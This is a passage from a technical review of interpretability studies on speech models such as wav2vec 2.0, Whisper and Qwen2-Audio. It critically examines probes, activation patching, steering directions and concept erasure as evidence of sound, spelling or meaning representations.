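The researchers ranked 334,008 recorded words by their closeness to the result and noted where the correct answer came. They then tried "false friends", pairs such as "beside" and "besides" in which the second word looks like a plural or a verb ending in "-s" but isn't one. They did this both with wav2vec 2.0's own activations and with a "word probe", a linear layer trained to extract whatever best distinguishes words:

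| Vector taken from | Average rank on real pairs, wav2vec 2.0 | On false friends | Average rank on real pairs, word probe | On false friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun plurals | 6.7 | 76 | 1 | 8.4 |
| Verbs with "-s" | 37 | 66 | 7.9 | 8.7 |

With vectors from unrelated word pairs, the average rank was 94,306. A plural vector therefore also works well on false friends, especially in the word probe, so most of its effect can't depend on the meaning "more than one". However, wav2vec 2.0's activations differed to some extent between real plurals and false friends.

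Another test used the word probe to compare "bays" and "base" as the counterpart of "bay". Both add a hissing sound, but only "bays" follows the rule for English plurals, which adds [z] after a vowel. On most of 35 such items, the result was always closer to the word that followed the rule. The vector therefore captures a regularity in how English words end. Gauthier and colleagues did not put the vectors back into the model to see how its output changed. If someone did so and "lip" became "lips", the test on "beside" would be a reason to doubt that they had added a plural meaning.

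### Translation as evidence of meaning

A sentence and its translation share a meaning but usually sound different. If a model gives them similar activations, it may represent something about meaning. But translations can also share sounds. For example, a sentence about taking a boda-boda (a motorcycle taxi) around Goma uses the same two words in English and Italian, and very similar-sounding ones in Chinese.

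Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, removed such clues. They paired English, French and German recordings with Mandarin and Japanese ones, filtered out proper nouns and Japanese loanwords, and had proficient speakers check the rest. This left between 67 and 108 sentences per language pair. For each recording, they searched for its translation by comparing encoder activations *X* and *Y* directly, matching every time step with the most similar one in the other recording:

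$$R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_{y \in Y} x^{\top}y, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\max_{x \in X} x^{\top}y, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Retrieval with Whisper large-v2 became less accurate without the shared sounds, but in the last encoder layers it stayed far above chance, which is about 1% for choosing the right sentence on the first try. This is some of the best evidence that a speech encoder represents meaning. The test used no trained probe, so the match must already exist in the activations.

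About 18% of Whisper's training data, or 125,000 hours, paired speech with English translations, according to Radford and colleagues. Shim and colleagues tested the effect of training on translation by comparing two versions of OWSM, an open model built like Whisper. The version trained on translation found translations more often, particularly in its last layers. The version trained only on transcription still did better than chance, but by much less. The two versions have similar designs and sizes, but the transcription-only version also used less restrictively licensed data, so translation may not be the only difference between them. In *TTA* (2025), a model trained on both transcription and translation was only slightly better at cross-lingual retrieval than models trained on transcription alone.

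In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) looked for the same kind of information in encoders that had never seen text. They trained a linear map from an encoder's averaged activations to a text model's vector for the English version of the spoken sentence. With one map for all languages, the best encoder, w2v-BERT-2.0, matched 47% of non-English recordings to the right sentence. Matching by length alone got 0.63% right in a smaller test.

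Names explain only part of this result. The researchers replaced names with phrases such as "the place" and tested each language with a map trained only on the others. W2v-BERT-2.0 still scored 33%, compared with 6% for WavLM, an encoder trained only on English.

Such a map can learn which sounds go with which English meanings, so its success partly reflects what the encoder has learned about word forms. Retrieval scores were also higher on Bible recordings with one speaker per language, where even the English-only encoder scored 48%, compared with 13% on recordings with many speakers. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier attribute this to the voice and recording conditions, which the map can use.

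Training on transcription alone raised one large encoder's score from 30% to 76%. This can be consistent with the finding that translation training matters most, because the higher score came from maps trained separately for each language, and transcription training made the activations more language-specific. Translation training may instead bring different languages together, so that no map is needed.

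### What an adapter passes to the language model

In a speech LLM, the adapter's output has to work as input to a language model, so it might resemble words or meanings more than sounds. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three models. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use encoders from Whisper. Phi-4-Multimodal has its own encoder, trained only for transcription.

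For each vector from the adapter, the researchers found the nearest token in the language model's vocabulary. They then compared the tokens that fell within a spoken word with the word itself, always in this order:

1. If any token matches the word exactly, the verdict is transcription.
2. If any token matches its translation, the verdict is translation.
3. If any token has a word-vector similarity of at least 0.54 with the word, the verdict is a semantic relative.
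4. If the tokens contain more than half of the word's sounds in the right order, the verdict is transliteration.

For example, the French word "mardi" (Tuesday) was nearest to "Sunday", so it counted as a semantic relative.

SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio often produced translations, even for languages that the speech LLMs had not been trained on. Phi-4-Multimodal produced far fewer translations and more fragments that sounded like the word. For "possible", its tokens included "PO", "ce" and "base". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that Whisper's translation training explains the difference.

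The order of the checks can make the results look more semantic than they are, because a word that passes the third check, for meaning, never reaches the fourth, for transliteration. If someone says "rat" and the nearest token is "cat", the two words may well be similar enough to count as semantic relatives. But "cat" also contains two of the three sounds of "rat" in the right order, so it would have passed as a transliteration. Interpreting sound-alike errors depends on these mixed cases, and the method counts them as semantic. Reporting both scores for every word would be more informative.

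Having more tokens per word also makes a semantic verdict more likely. Qwen2-Audio uses about ten tokens for a short word like "lice". If each token had a 2% chance of being related to the word, 18% of words would pass the third check by accident. The method could explain at most about half of the words in a transcript, and nobody knows what the adapter's vectors represent for the rest.

The order can't fully explain the contrast between the models, since it was the same for all three. But a second test complicates the story. The researchers averaged each adapter's output over whole sentences and checked whether sentences that people consider similar in meaning had similar vectors:

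| Model | Correlation with human judgements, encoder | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Phi-4-Multimodal, whose nearest tokens looked phonetic, did far better than Qwen2-Audio, whose nearest tokens often looked semantic. Nearest tokens therefore show only part of what an adapter's output contains, and a Whisper encoder doesn't guarantee that sentence meaning is easy to read from it.

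### Models that pass through text

Some speech language models have no adapter. Researchers train them on sequences that switch between speech tokens and written words, such as the text "the monkey climbed", then speech tokens for "the tall", then the text "tree". Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found that such models convert speech into text internally without being trained to transcribe.

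The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens that layer favours. In a model based on Llama 3.2, it showed that the first few layers favoured speech tokens, most of the middle layers favoured text, and the last few returned to speech. For 62% of spoken words, the correct written word was among the top ten tokens in at least one layer at some point during the word. This is a generous criterion, but other words of similar frequency met it much less often. Two other decoding methods gave similar results.

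The effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Started from a text model | Share of training data with speech and text interleaved | Spoken word in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | One third | 49% |
| Yes | None | 4% |
| Yes | Five sixths | 3% |
| No | One third | 2% |

The written word often formed gradually. In the middle layers, "white" first appeared as "why" and "lime" as "lie", and in one case "lime" ended up as "line". A sound-alike error can therefore arise while the model is transcribing the word internally. Once the model has "rice" instead of "lice", its later layers can use what the language model has learned about rice, so an intervention that altered only a consonant could change the meaning of the model's answer.

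The middle layers also contained predictions of what would come next. After a spoken prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, "London" could be read from these layers although nobody had said it. An intervention on them could affect the current word, the expected next word or both.

### Information that is readable but not used

Sternberg and colleagues caution that their methods show which information is accessible in a model, not whether the model uses it. An experiment on French shows how much the accessible information can differ from what a model uses. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a recogniser has to use another word, such as "le" or "les", to choose the spelling. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) compares Whisper with fine-tuned encoders from the wav2vec 2.0 family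 on 1,000 recordings with homophones like these.

In both kinds of model, a probe could detect from the encoder whether the ambiguous word was singular or plural. In Whisper, the probe worked increasingly well in the upper layers, with a jump at layer 20 of 24 in the medium-sized version. When the researchers then silenced "les" in the audio, the wav2vec 2.0 models became much less confident in the correct spelling, but Whisper was hardly affected, because its decoder still had the written "les" it had already produced. When they kept the audio intact and replaced the written "les" with an unknown token, Whisper's confidence fell sharply.

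Whisper's encoder contained readable information about number, but the decoder still became less confident when the written clue was missing. Some of this drop may not be specific to number, since an unknown token could disturb the decoder wherever it appears. Replacing an irrelevant word with an unknown token would have tested this.

Probes can also succeed for trivial reasons. In Whisper's decoder, a probe for telling singular from plural words was highly accurate even when the network had random weights, because a word's spelling reveals which it is. Similarly, probes that sort Whisper's encoder activations into categories of meaning can't show by themselves that the model uses those categories.

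### Where could an intervention change meaning?

The evidence makes some locations better candidates than others:

| Model | Most plausible location | What else an intervention there could change |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Middle layers, around 7 to 9 of 12 | Word identity, sound patterns, grammar |
| Whisper | Last encoder layers and the decoder | Context, spelling, language |
| Speech LLM with adapter | Language model, possibly the adapter's output | Word identity, expected next words |
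| Interleaved speech-text model | Middle layers | Hidden transcription, expected next words |

In the wav2vec-style encoders that Krahn and Fosler-Lussier tested, sentence meaning was easiest to read well before the last layer, at layer 14 of 24 in the smallest encoder and layer 28 of 128 in the largest. After that, the activations became more like the audio input again. Fine-tuning for transcription kept sentence meaning readable in later layers, so results from a self-supervised encoder may not apply to its fine-tuned version.

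In Whisper, the last encoder layers are the strongest candidates for representing meaning, but even there, a change in the transcribed words need not come from a change in meaning. Shim and colleagues had Whisper transcribe Javanese, which it doesn't officially support, and fed the decoder activations from layer 29 instead of the final layer, 32. The share of wrong characters fell from 41.3% to 36.1%, and the transcripts contained fewer Indonesian words and followed the Javanese sounds more closely. The researchers had expected earlier layers to be less tied to the meanings of particular languages. But the last three layers might equally favour the spellings or word forms of languages that Whisper transcribes well, and we can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right.

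## When Whisper's encoder is disrupted, is it meaning that changes?

The evidence that Whisper's last encoder layers carry sentence meaning comes from reading their activations. Glazer and colleagues instead changed the activations and concluded that "semantic influence originates in the encoder". Their experiment shows that a change in the encoder can switch Whisper's output from an expected word to the spoken one, but not that the change acted on meaning, and it may not even have acted on expectation.

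### The "lice" and "rice" experiment

Glazer and colleagues ran their 700 synthetic sentences through Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio. They kept those that the model transcribed correctly except for writing the expected word instead of the spoken one, as in "white rice" for "white lice". They then patched white-noise activations into attention blocks, individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the encoder and decoder.

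| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual errors in 700 sentences | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

The version that Glazer and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the same figures and draws the same conclusion.

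The encoder and decoder rows add up to more than the total, so many sentences could be restored through either one. If the total counts every sentence restored by at least one route, 120 of Whisper's 136 were restored through both, ten only through the encoder and six only through the decoder. Glazer and colleagues call the encoder particularly effective, but in Whisper it restored four more sentences than the decoder. The difference is clearer in Qwen2-Audio, where 29 sentences were restored only through the encoder and five only through the decoder.

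If Qwen2-Audio's encoder is a frozen copy of Whisper's, as reported, it can't explain why Qwen2-Audio made so many more errors than Whisper. On at least 98 sentences, Qwen2-Audio wrote the expected word when Whisper did not, so its tendency to write that word must have come partly from the language model or its instructions.

### What counts as a restored sentence?

Glazer and colleagues do not state what counts as a restored sentence or which strengths α they tried. They define a patch as a change to one selected component, yet they report a single total for the whole encoder, so they probably counted a sentence as restored if any one patch worked. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, which makes 64 attempts per sentence before counting single heads or different strengths.

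With that many attempts, even arbitrary changes will often succeed. If each of the 64 had an independent 3% chance of restoring the spoken word, at least one would succeed in 86% of sentences, very close to the reported 85%. With five strengths per component, a 0.6% chance per attempt would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, because a sentence in which "lice" and "rice" are nearly tied will flip under many patches, while another will flip under none. Still, the 85% could come from one component that reliably removes the influence of expectation or from dozens that each flip a few sentences.

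Another experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that tend to make Whisper repeat itself, and patched its decoder with activations from clean speech. Patching only layer 23's cross-attention, the part of the decoder that draws on the encoder's output, stopped 76% of the repetitions. Patching self-attention or feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect, which shows that disturbing the decoder is not enough to stop the repetition. The "lice" experiment did not compare components in this way.

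### What happened to the sentences that were already right?

Glazer and colleagues patched only the sentences with errors, where a switch from "rice" to "lice" is an improvement and nothing can get worse. They do not report how the same patches affect the other 547 sentences.

This selection can make random damage look like a repair. Suppose the gap between the two words' scores follows a bell curve across the 700 sentences, with 153 on the wrong side of zero, and a disturbance adds random error with the same spread. The disturbance would correct about 47 of the 153 errors and introduce about 98 new ones among the other sentences, raising the total from 153 to 204. A researcher who patched only the 153 sentences would see the 47 corrections and none of the new errors.

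The missing sentences would also make a good test, because the context favours the unspoken word in all 700 sentences, including those that Whisper transcribed correctly. A patch that removes the effect of context should therefore raise the score of the spoken word in nearly all of them, while random damage should raise it in some and lower it in others.

### Does a change in the encoder locate the expectation there?

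Even if the patches work reliably, the expectation could be entirely in the decoder, which combines it with the encoder's output. By the time the decoder chooses between "rice" and "lice", it has already written "white", which is enough to create an expectation of "rice". Say the audio favours "lice" by three points and the decoder's expectation favours "rice" by four, so Whisper writes "rice". An encoder patch that happens to raise the audio's support for "lice" to five points would make Whisper write "lice", even though the encoder held no expectation and the decoder's did not change.

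Other experiments suggest that Whisper processes much of the context in the decoder. Mohebbi and colleagues also measured how much a clue such as "les" contributes to the activations of the ambiguous word after it. In the encoder of Whisper medium, the contribution was hardly larger than in an untrained network, apart from slight rises in layers 19 to 21 and in the last two of the 24 layers. The contribution was prominent in the decoder. However, in probes for singular and plural, the gap between encoder and decoder was smaller in larger versions of Whisper, and Mohebbi and colleagues did not test Whisper large.

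Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026), in *Under the hood*, tested Whisper large-v3 and a large version of wav2vec 2.0. They covered or replaced single sounds with noise or silence, in both English and made-up words, and used probes to test whether the encoder still represented how the missing sound is articulated. Wav2vec 2.0 restored the sounds more successfully than Whisper, and its activations were easier to classify in real words. An encoder strongly biased towards known words should be good at restoring missing sounds, so Whisper's weaker result counts a little against Glazer and colleagues' reading. However, an encoder could have this bias without rebuilding each sound in a word.

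### What does white noise do to the model?

Whisper can process white noise, but it never normally has noise activations in one component and speech activations in all the others. In that state, it may not behave as it usually does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show geometrically how mixing two normal states can produce an abnormal one. If a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius *r*, taking one coordinate from each of two points on its edge can give a point 1.41*r* from the centre. They found such departures with three common methods of intervention in text models. A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model does not normally use and still produce the answer the researcher hoped for.

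How often this happens is uncertain. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways into four text models without changing their ordinary answers. They then trained interventions to switch a pronoun between "he" and "she". With the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of successful switches depended mainly on the artificial pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of an unusual pathway, but in one test on Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did. The artificial pathways mattered most when the researchers searched for an intervention that worked, and trying many components on the same sentences is also a search.

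The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the effect of noise on text models is highly sensitive to its level, and that slightly too little lets the model recover its original answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with swapping a word for another suitable one. The swap keeps the input natural and provides a specific wrong answer to compare with the right one. The closest equivalent for Whisper is a second spoken sentence.

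*Represented but Ignored* addresses non-specific damage by comparing patches in audio-language models. Patching one position in a late layer changed the answer, while patching the same position in the first layer had almost no effect. Replacing every position in the late layer could move the answer in the opposite direction. This last result calls for caution about the "lice" experiment, because Glazer and colleagues define a patch as covering a component's whole activation, not just the moment when the speaker says "lice".

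### Predictability without meaning

Even if a patch reliably removed an expectation from the encoder, it might not have affected meaning. A model can learn from word sequences alone that "rice" often follows "white", as with "raining cats and dogs". The expectation could also be for familiar words in general, as in the Ganong effect. The 700 sentences do not distinguish these possibilities from an effect of meaning.

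There is some evidence that Whisper's encoder is sensitive to word sequences. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* trained a probe to recognise "up" as an ordinary preposition in Whisper small, then applied it to phrases such as "pick up". In the decoder, "up" looked less like the preposition when the verb made it more predictable. The final encoder layer showed the same tendency, but the effect was uncertain because its 95% interval just included zero. The analysis controlled for how long speakers took to say "up", so shorter pronunciation in familiar phrases does not explain the pattern.

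A preference based on nearby words would also fit the "run" and "rum" experiment, in which an earlier sentence about a relevant topic did not help Whisper.

### Can a probe tell countries from clothing by their sound?

Glazer and colleagues' second argument for meaning comes from probes. They synthesised speech for 50 words or phrases in each of 11 categories, such as animals, fruits and tools, averaged the encoder's activations over time, and trained linear classifiers to separate pairs of categories. In the last layer the classifiers averaged 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose through the upper layers, and some pairs were already fairly easy to separate in layers 18 to 21.

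The test words were probably new to the classifier, so it could not simply have memorised which word belongs where. But words in the same category often sound alike. The appendix gives averages for five categories in layer 31, and ordinary English vocabulary suggests some clues that a classifier could use:

| Category | Average accuracy | Typical clues in the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 91.2% | "-ia" and "-land", several syllables |
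| Professions | 84.2% | "-er", "-or" and "-ist" |
| Body parts | 82.7% | Mostly one syllable |
| Academic subjects | 73.0% | "-ology" and "-ics", several syllables |
| Clothing | 72.6% | Mostly one or two syllables |

"Finland" sounds more like "Poland" than like "shirt". Country names are also proper nouns, which Whisper capitalizes, so its encoder may represent that difference in spelling. But shared endings can't explain the whole ranking, because academic subjects have some of the most regular endings in English and were still among the hardest categories in the table.

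A word's duration could also help a linear classifier. Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, so if the average covers the whole window, a word that lasts 0.8 seconds contributes twice as much to it as one that lasts 0.4 seconds. Glazer and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the padding from the average.

A phoneme-only baseline would measure how well such clues alone predict a word's category. The researcher converts each word into its speech sounds and counts the individual sounds and the pairs of neighbouring sounds, then adds the final sounds, the number of syllables and the duration of the recording. The same kind of classifier learns from these features, with the same training and test words. If it reached 80%, sound could account for most of the encoder probe's accuracy. If it reached only 55%, the encoder would have to contain something else that distinguishes the categories.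 A stricter version would also put all words with the same ending in the same set, so that "Finland" is never in the training set when "Poland" is in the test set.

The rise in accuracy through the layers could also reflect sound rather than meaning. In Gessinger and colleagues' study, the articulation of speech sounds became easier to read from early to late encoder layers, which would help a classifier that relied on endings.

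Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Eleven categories make 55 pairs, but the main text of the first version reports 66, which would require 12 categories, and its appendix reports 47. The AAAI version omits the 66 and refers readers to the same appendix. If every category was paired with every other, a mean of 85.6% would require the six categories missing from the table to average about 90%, nearly as high as countries. The appendix also describes the activations as 768 numbers long, which is the width of Whisper small, while the large model uses 1,280.

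The scores for individual pairs are coarse. The four in the appendix (100% twice, 96.7% and 93.3%) are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 test words per pair. If so, the best and worst of these scores differ by two words.

### Comparing the candidate words inside the decoder

Glazer and colleagues also measured sound and meaning separately, though not in the "lice" sentences. They took 100 recordings in each of six languages and used the logit lens to find the five most likely tokens at each decoder layer. They then compared these with the model's final output token.

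They measured closeness in sound with a phoneme error rate, the share of speech sounds that would have to change to turn one token into the other. Replacing a sound with another of the same family, such as one vowel with another, counted as half a change. They measured closeness in meaning with the cosine similarity of fastText word vectors, which are learned from text. Whisper's candidates were closer to the final token than Qwen2-Audio's were, in sound at every layer and in fastText similarity at most layers. In both models, the candidates became much closer in sound at around layer 25.

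These results can't show whether the candidates resembled the final token because of meaning. FastText builds its vectors partly from strings of letters, so "lice" and "rice" have somewhat more similar vectors because they share "ice". Related forms such as "run" and "running" are close on both measures. Once the final token is among the five candidates, it adds a perfect match to both averages, so they improve as the model settles on its answer.

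The measurements also come from the decoder during ordinary transcription, so they do not show what the encoder represents or what a patch changes. They would be more useful if taken before and after a patch on the "lice" sentences, using word vectors that do not depend on spelling. A patch that weakened the meaning of "rice" should also lower the scores of words such as "noodles".

### The case for meaning, and a result that would confirm it

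These objections only partly answer one argument from Glazer and colleagues. Listeners and speech recognisers normally rely more on context when they lose some of the sound. Noise in the encoder should therefore have produced more "rice", but the patches produced "lice".

Their own work includes an example of the usual effect, in which the decoder has poor information about the sound and produces something fluent and likely. When they passed the output of encoder layer 26 straight to Whisper's decoder, skipping the last six layers, a sentence that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". A plain loss of acoustic detail can't explain why the patches restored the spoken word in up to 85% of the errors. Either the patches weakened an expectation, or their effects varied enough that one of many attempts usually succeeded.

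The translation test by Shim and colleagues is independent evidence that Whisper's encoder represents the meaning of a sentence. The encoder could plausibly use that information to favour "rice", so Glazer and colleagues' conclusion is believable. But the test does not show that this information caused the 153 errors.

To test whether the encoder holds an expectation, a researcher could use half of the 700 sentences to choose one component and one strength, then apply that patch to the other half, including the sentences that Whisper already transcribed correctly. If the encoder does hold an expectation, the spoken word's score should rise in nearly all of those sentences, but not after a neutral lead-in. Other changes of equal size should not have the same effect.

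To confirm that the expectation depends on meaning, researchers would need to compare sentences where it comes from meaning with sentences where it comes from a fixed phrase. Suppose a speaker says "feather" where the listener expects "weather". In "she felt under the feather", the expectation comes from a fixed phrase about being ill. In "the sailors read the forecast and worried about the feather", it comes from what the sentence is about. The test would need many such pairs, matched so that a text-only model assigns "weather" the same probability in both sentences. If the patch restores "feather" mainly in sentences like the one about the sailors, Glazer and colleagues are probably right about meaning. If it works equally well in both kinds, predictability is enough to explain the result.

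## What do steering and erasing directions in speech models change?

Adding or removing a single direction gives a researcher more control than patching in white noise, because the researcher chooses the comparison that defines the direction, such as voiced against voiceless consonants. But a direction can capture more than the property it is named for, so it helps to start with one whose effect is clearly on sound.

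### Turning [p] into [b]

[d] and [t] differ mainly in voicing, and so do [b] and [p]. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether encoders represent this difference as a direction. If they do, adding it to [p] should give something close to [b]:

$$r_{[b]} \approx r_{[p]} + \lambda\,(r_{[d]} - r_{[t]})$$

Each *r* is a layer's activation averaged over the time steps of one spoken sound, and λ is 1 in the basic test. The researchers used large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, all trained only on English recordings, but the test covered 96 languages. It contained groups of four sounds related like these, 236 from English and 468 from the other 95 languages, covering 19 features of speech sounds.

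The researchers measured how similar the computed vector was to recordings of a real [b]. A group counted as a success if this similarity was higher than the average similarity between [b] and other sounds, and lower than that between two recordings of [b]. At each representation's best layer, the success rates were:

| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
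| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC (a compact description of the spectrum) | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

In the other languages, 68% of the groups included at least one sound that the English data lacked, so WavLM's result does not depend on English sounds alone.

The criterion is lenient because [p] resembles [b] more than most sounds do, so an unchanged [p] might pass. A second test avoids this problem by comparing the differences themselves, for example whether [d] minus [t] resembles [b] minus [p] more than a mismatched difference. The encoders again did better than the spectral measures.

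The scaling experiment is more convincing. Choi and colleagues computed a voicing direction by subtracting the average for all voiceless consonants from the average for all voiced ones. They multiplied this direction by a factor λ between −5 and +5, added it to WavLM's final layer during one consonant, and turned the activations back into audio with a vocoder, a network trained for that purpose. They did the same for seven other features, with 3,000 recordings per feature. In every case the measured sound changed gradually and in the expected direction. For [b], vocal fold vibration started earlier when λ was positive and later when it was negative.

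Of the five explanations, only altered sound encoding plausibly fits this experiment. The direction is an average over consonants in many unrelated words, so it can't depend on the meaning of one word or its fit with one sentence. The researchers measured audio, so the output wasn't selected from a vocabulary of competing words. The effects of non-specific damage would not reverse when λ changes sign. But the researchers used only one vocoder, which may have affected some of the results.

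### When a change in voicing looks like a change in meaning

Suppose a researcher adds the voicing direction, multiplied by λ, to a recogniser's activations during the /p/ of "pan". The model initially scores "pan" five points above "ban", and each unit of λ shifts the difference by two points towards "ban" (both figures are invented). At λ = 3, "ban" leads by one point. The switch doesn't involve the model's representations of what either word means. The same addition should turn "pin" into "bin" and the meaningless "pa" into "ba".

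With a different set of words, a change in sound could easily look like a change in meaning. Voicing the first consonant turns "pear" into "bear", "peas" into "bees" and "coat" into "goat", so three words that don't name animals become three that do. A researcher who subtracted the average activation for the original words from the average for the animal words might call the result an animal direction. If adding that direction also turned "pan" into "ban", voicing would be the better explanation.

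A direction estimated from a few examples can also mix several properties of sound. Vectors from a single pair of consonants had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the averaged direction, probably because the two sounds in a pair often differ in more than one feature. A few hundred samples of varied sounds were enough to give a stable average. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated directions from less than a minute of phonetically transcribed speech, and these directions could identify even sounds missing from the training data.

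The directions can still overlap after averaging. The voicing direction, for example, overlaps with the nasality direction because nasal consonants such as /m/ are normally voiced. Steering strongly towards voicing might therefore turn "pan" into "man" instead of "ban".

The effect also depends on which time steps are changed. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* that a single time step in the later layers also carries features of the sounds immediately before and after it. The directions for the previous, current and next sound are nearly at right angles. If voicing is added only during the /p/, the vowel's time steps therefore still carry evidence that the previous consonant was voiceless, and the recogniser may still write "pan". An intervention on the vowel could also change the consonant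 in the output.

### Erasing "text" from speech LLMs

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, describe the calculation behind LEACE, the concept-erasure method that Billa used:

$$\tilde{h} = h - Ph, \qquad P = W^{-1}UU^{\top}W$$

The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The columns of *U* are the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the labels. Subtracting *Ph* removes the part of the activation that varies with the labels.

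Billa applied erasers for different labels to Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. They acted every time the model ran, including while it wrote its answer. The models heard synthetic speech and had to classify news by topic (four choices), judge sentiment (two choices) or answer commonsense questions (five choices). Accuracy was as follows, with 1,000 items per task:

| What the eraser removed | Dimensions | Ultravox: topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Qwen2-Audio: topic | Sentiment | Commonsense |
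|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 80.6% | 83.0% | 63.6% |
| "Text" (first word) | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Characters at each time step | 49 | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 6.5% |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 75.1% | 79.1% | 57.1% |
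| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 51.0% |

Billa concludes that the models need the directions that predict text. This is plausible, but "text" here means written form. The main eraser used the first word of each utterance as its label, and two others used characters. With these labels, "couch" and "sofa" are as different as "couch" and "table". English spelling also follows pronunciation fairly closely, so directions that predict the letter L may carry the sound /l/. An eraser that removes the difference between "lice" and "rice" could remove spelling, sound, meaning or all three.

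The character erasers also affected the two models differently. Removing characters at each time step severely reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy, while Ultravox kept much of its accuracy on sentiment and commonsense questions. Billa attributes this to the probes, because an eraser can only remove what its probe can find. At the first layer, a probe could recover half of the characters from Qwen2-Audio but only 3% from Ultravox. A weak effect on Ultravox therefore doesn't mean that it relied little on the order of the characters.

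### Why zero is a suspicious score

In another experiment, Billa extracted the partly garbled text that had formed in Ultravox's last layer and gave it to an unmodified copy of the same language model. The copy's accuracy on sentiment was 51.3%, close to the score of about 50% expected on a two-choice question from a model with no information about the sentence.

The models that scored 0.0% on 1,000 two-choice questions had probably stopped giving usable answers. Guessing would have scored about 50%, and choosing the wrong answer every time would require information about the right one. Ultravox's score of 19.4% after character frequencies were erased suggests the same problem. If its usable answers were guesses, it gave usable answers to only about 39% of the questions.

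The erasure may have disrupted text generation as well as audio processing. LEACE normally subtracts the average activation before it projects. Billa skipped this step because the average came from audio positions, and subtracting it made the models collapse when they generated text. The erased directions also came from audio, but the eraser still acted while the model generated its answer. Without the subtraction, it also removed whatever all activations have in common along those directions.

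Lost information could still be part of the cause, because a model that can't recognize the speech may reply that it heard nothing. To separate this cause from the other, a researcher could report how many answers were usable and compare the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" directly.

Incomplete erasure makes it even harder to attribute the zeros to lost information. LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the labels from the data used to fit the eraser, but when Naowarat and colleagues erased speech sounds from HuBERT, a classifier could still recover substantial information about them from new recordings. In the text model BERT, two methods found different sets of directions that each predicted gender well, so removing one set might not remove the concept.

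### What the random comparison leaves unmatched

Random erasure caused much less harm than text erasure, but Billa matched the two only in the number of dimensions erased. A random set of 159 directions in a space of about 4,096 dimensions contains, on average, 3.9% of an activation's squared length. Directions that predict the first word could contain much more, because LEACE selects them for how consistently they differ between utterances. The text eraser may therefore have changed the activations far more, and a fairer comparison would match the size of the change.

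The table shows that the number of dimensions removed is a poor guide to the damage. In all three tasks, removing two directions for pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's accuracy more than removing 159 random ones. Random erasure still cut accuracy in a test of recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, from 40.8% to 18.9% in Ultravox and from 43.5% to 19.1% in Qwen2-Audio.

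Erasing pitch and energy also removed some information about text. In Qwen2-Audio, it lowered the share of characters that a probe could recover by up to 0.25, at a layer where the share had been 0.49. The acoustic and text directions therefore overlap, perhaps because vowels are louder than most consonants and pitch exists only when the vocal folds vibrate. This means that erasing pitch and energy can also remove part of the difference between "pan" and "ban".

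In Ultravox, accuracy fell by 13 to 20 percentage points on the three tasks in the table, but the share of recoverable characters changed by less than 0.03, so something other than a loss of readable text must have caused the drop. Billa suggests the eraser may have captured artefacts of the synthetic voices, since Ultravox lost only about 3 points on natural emotional speech.

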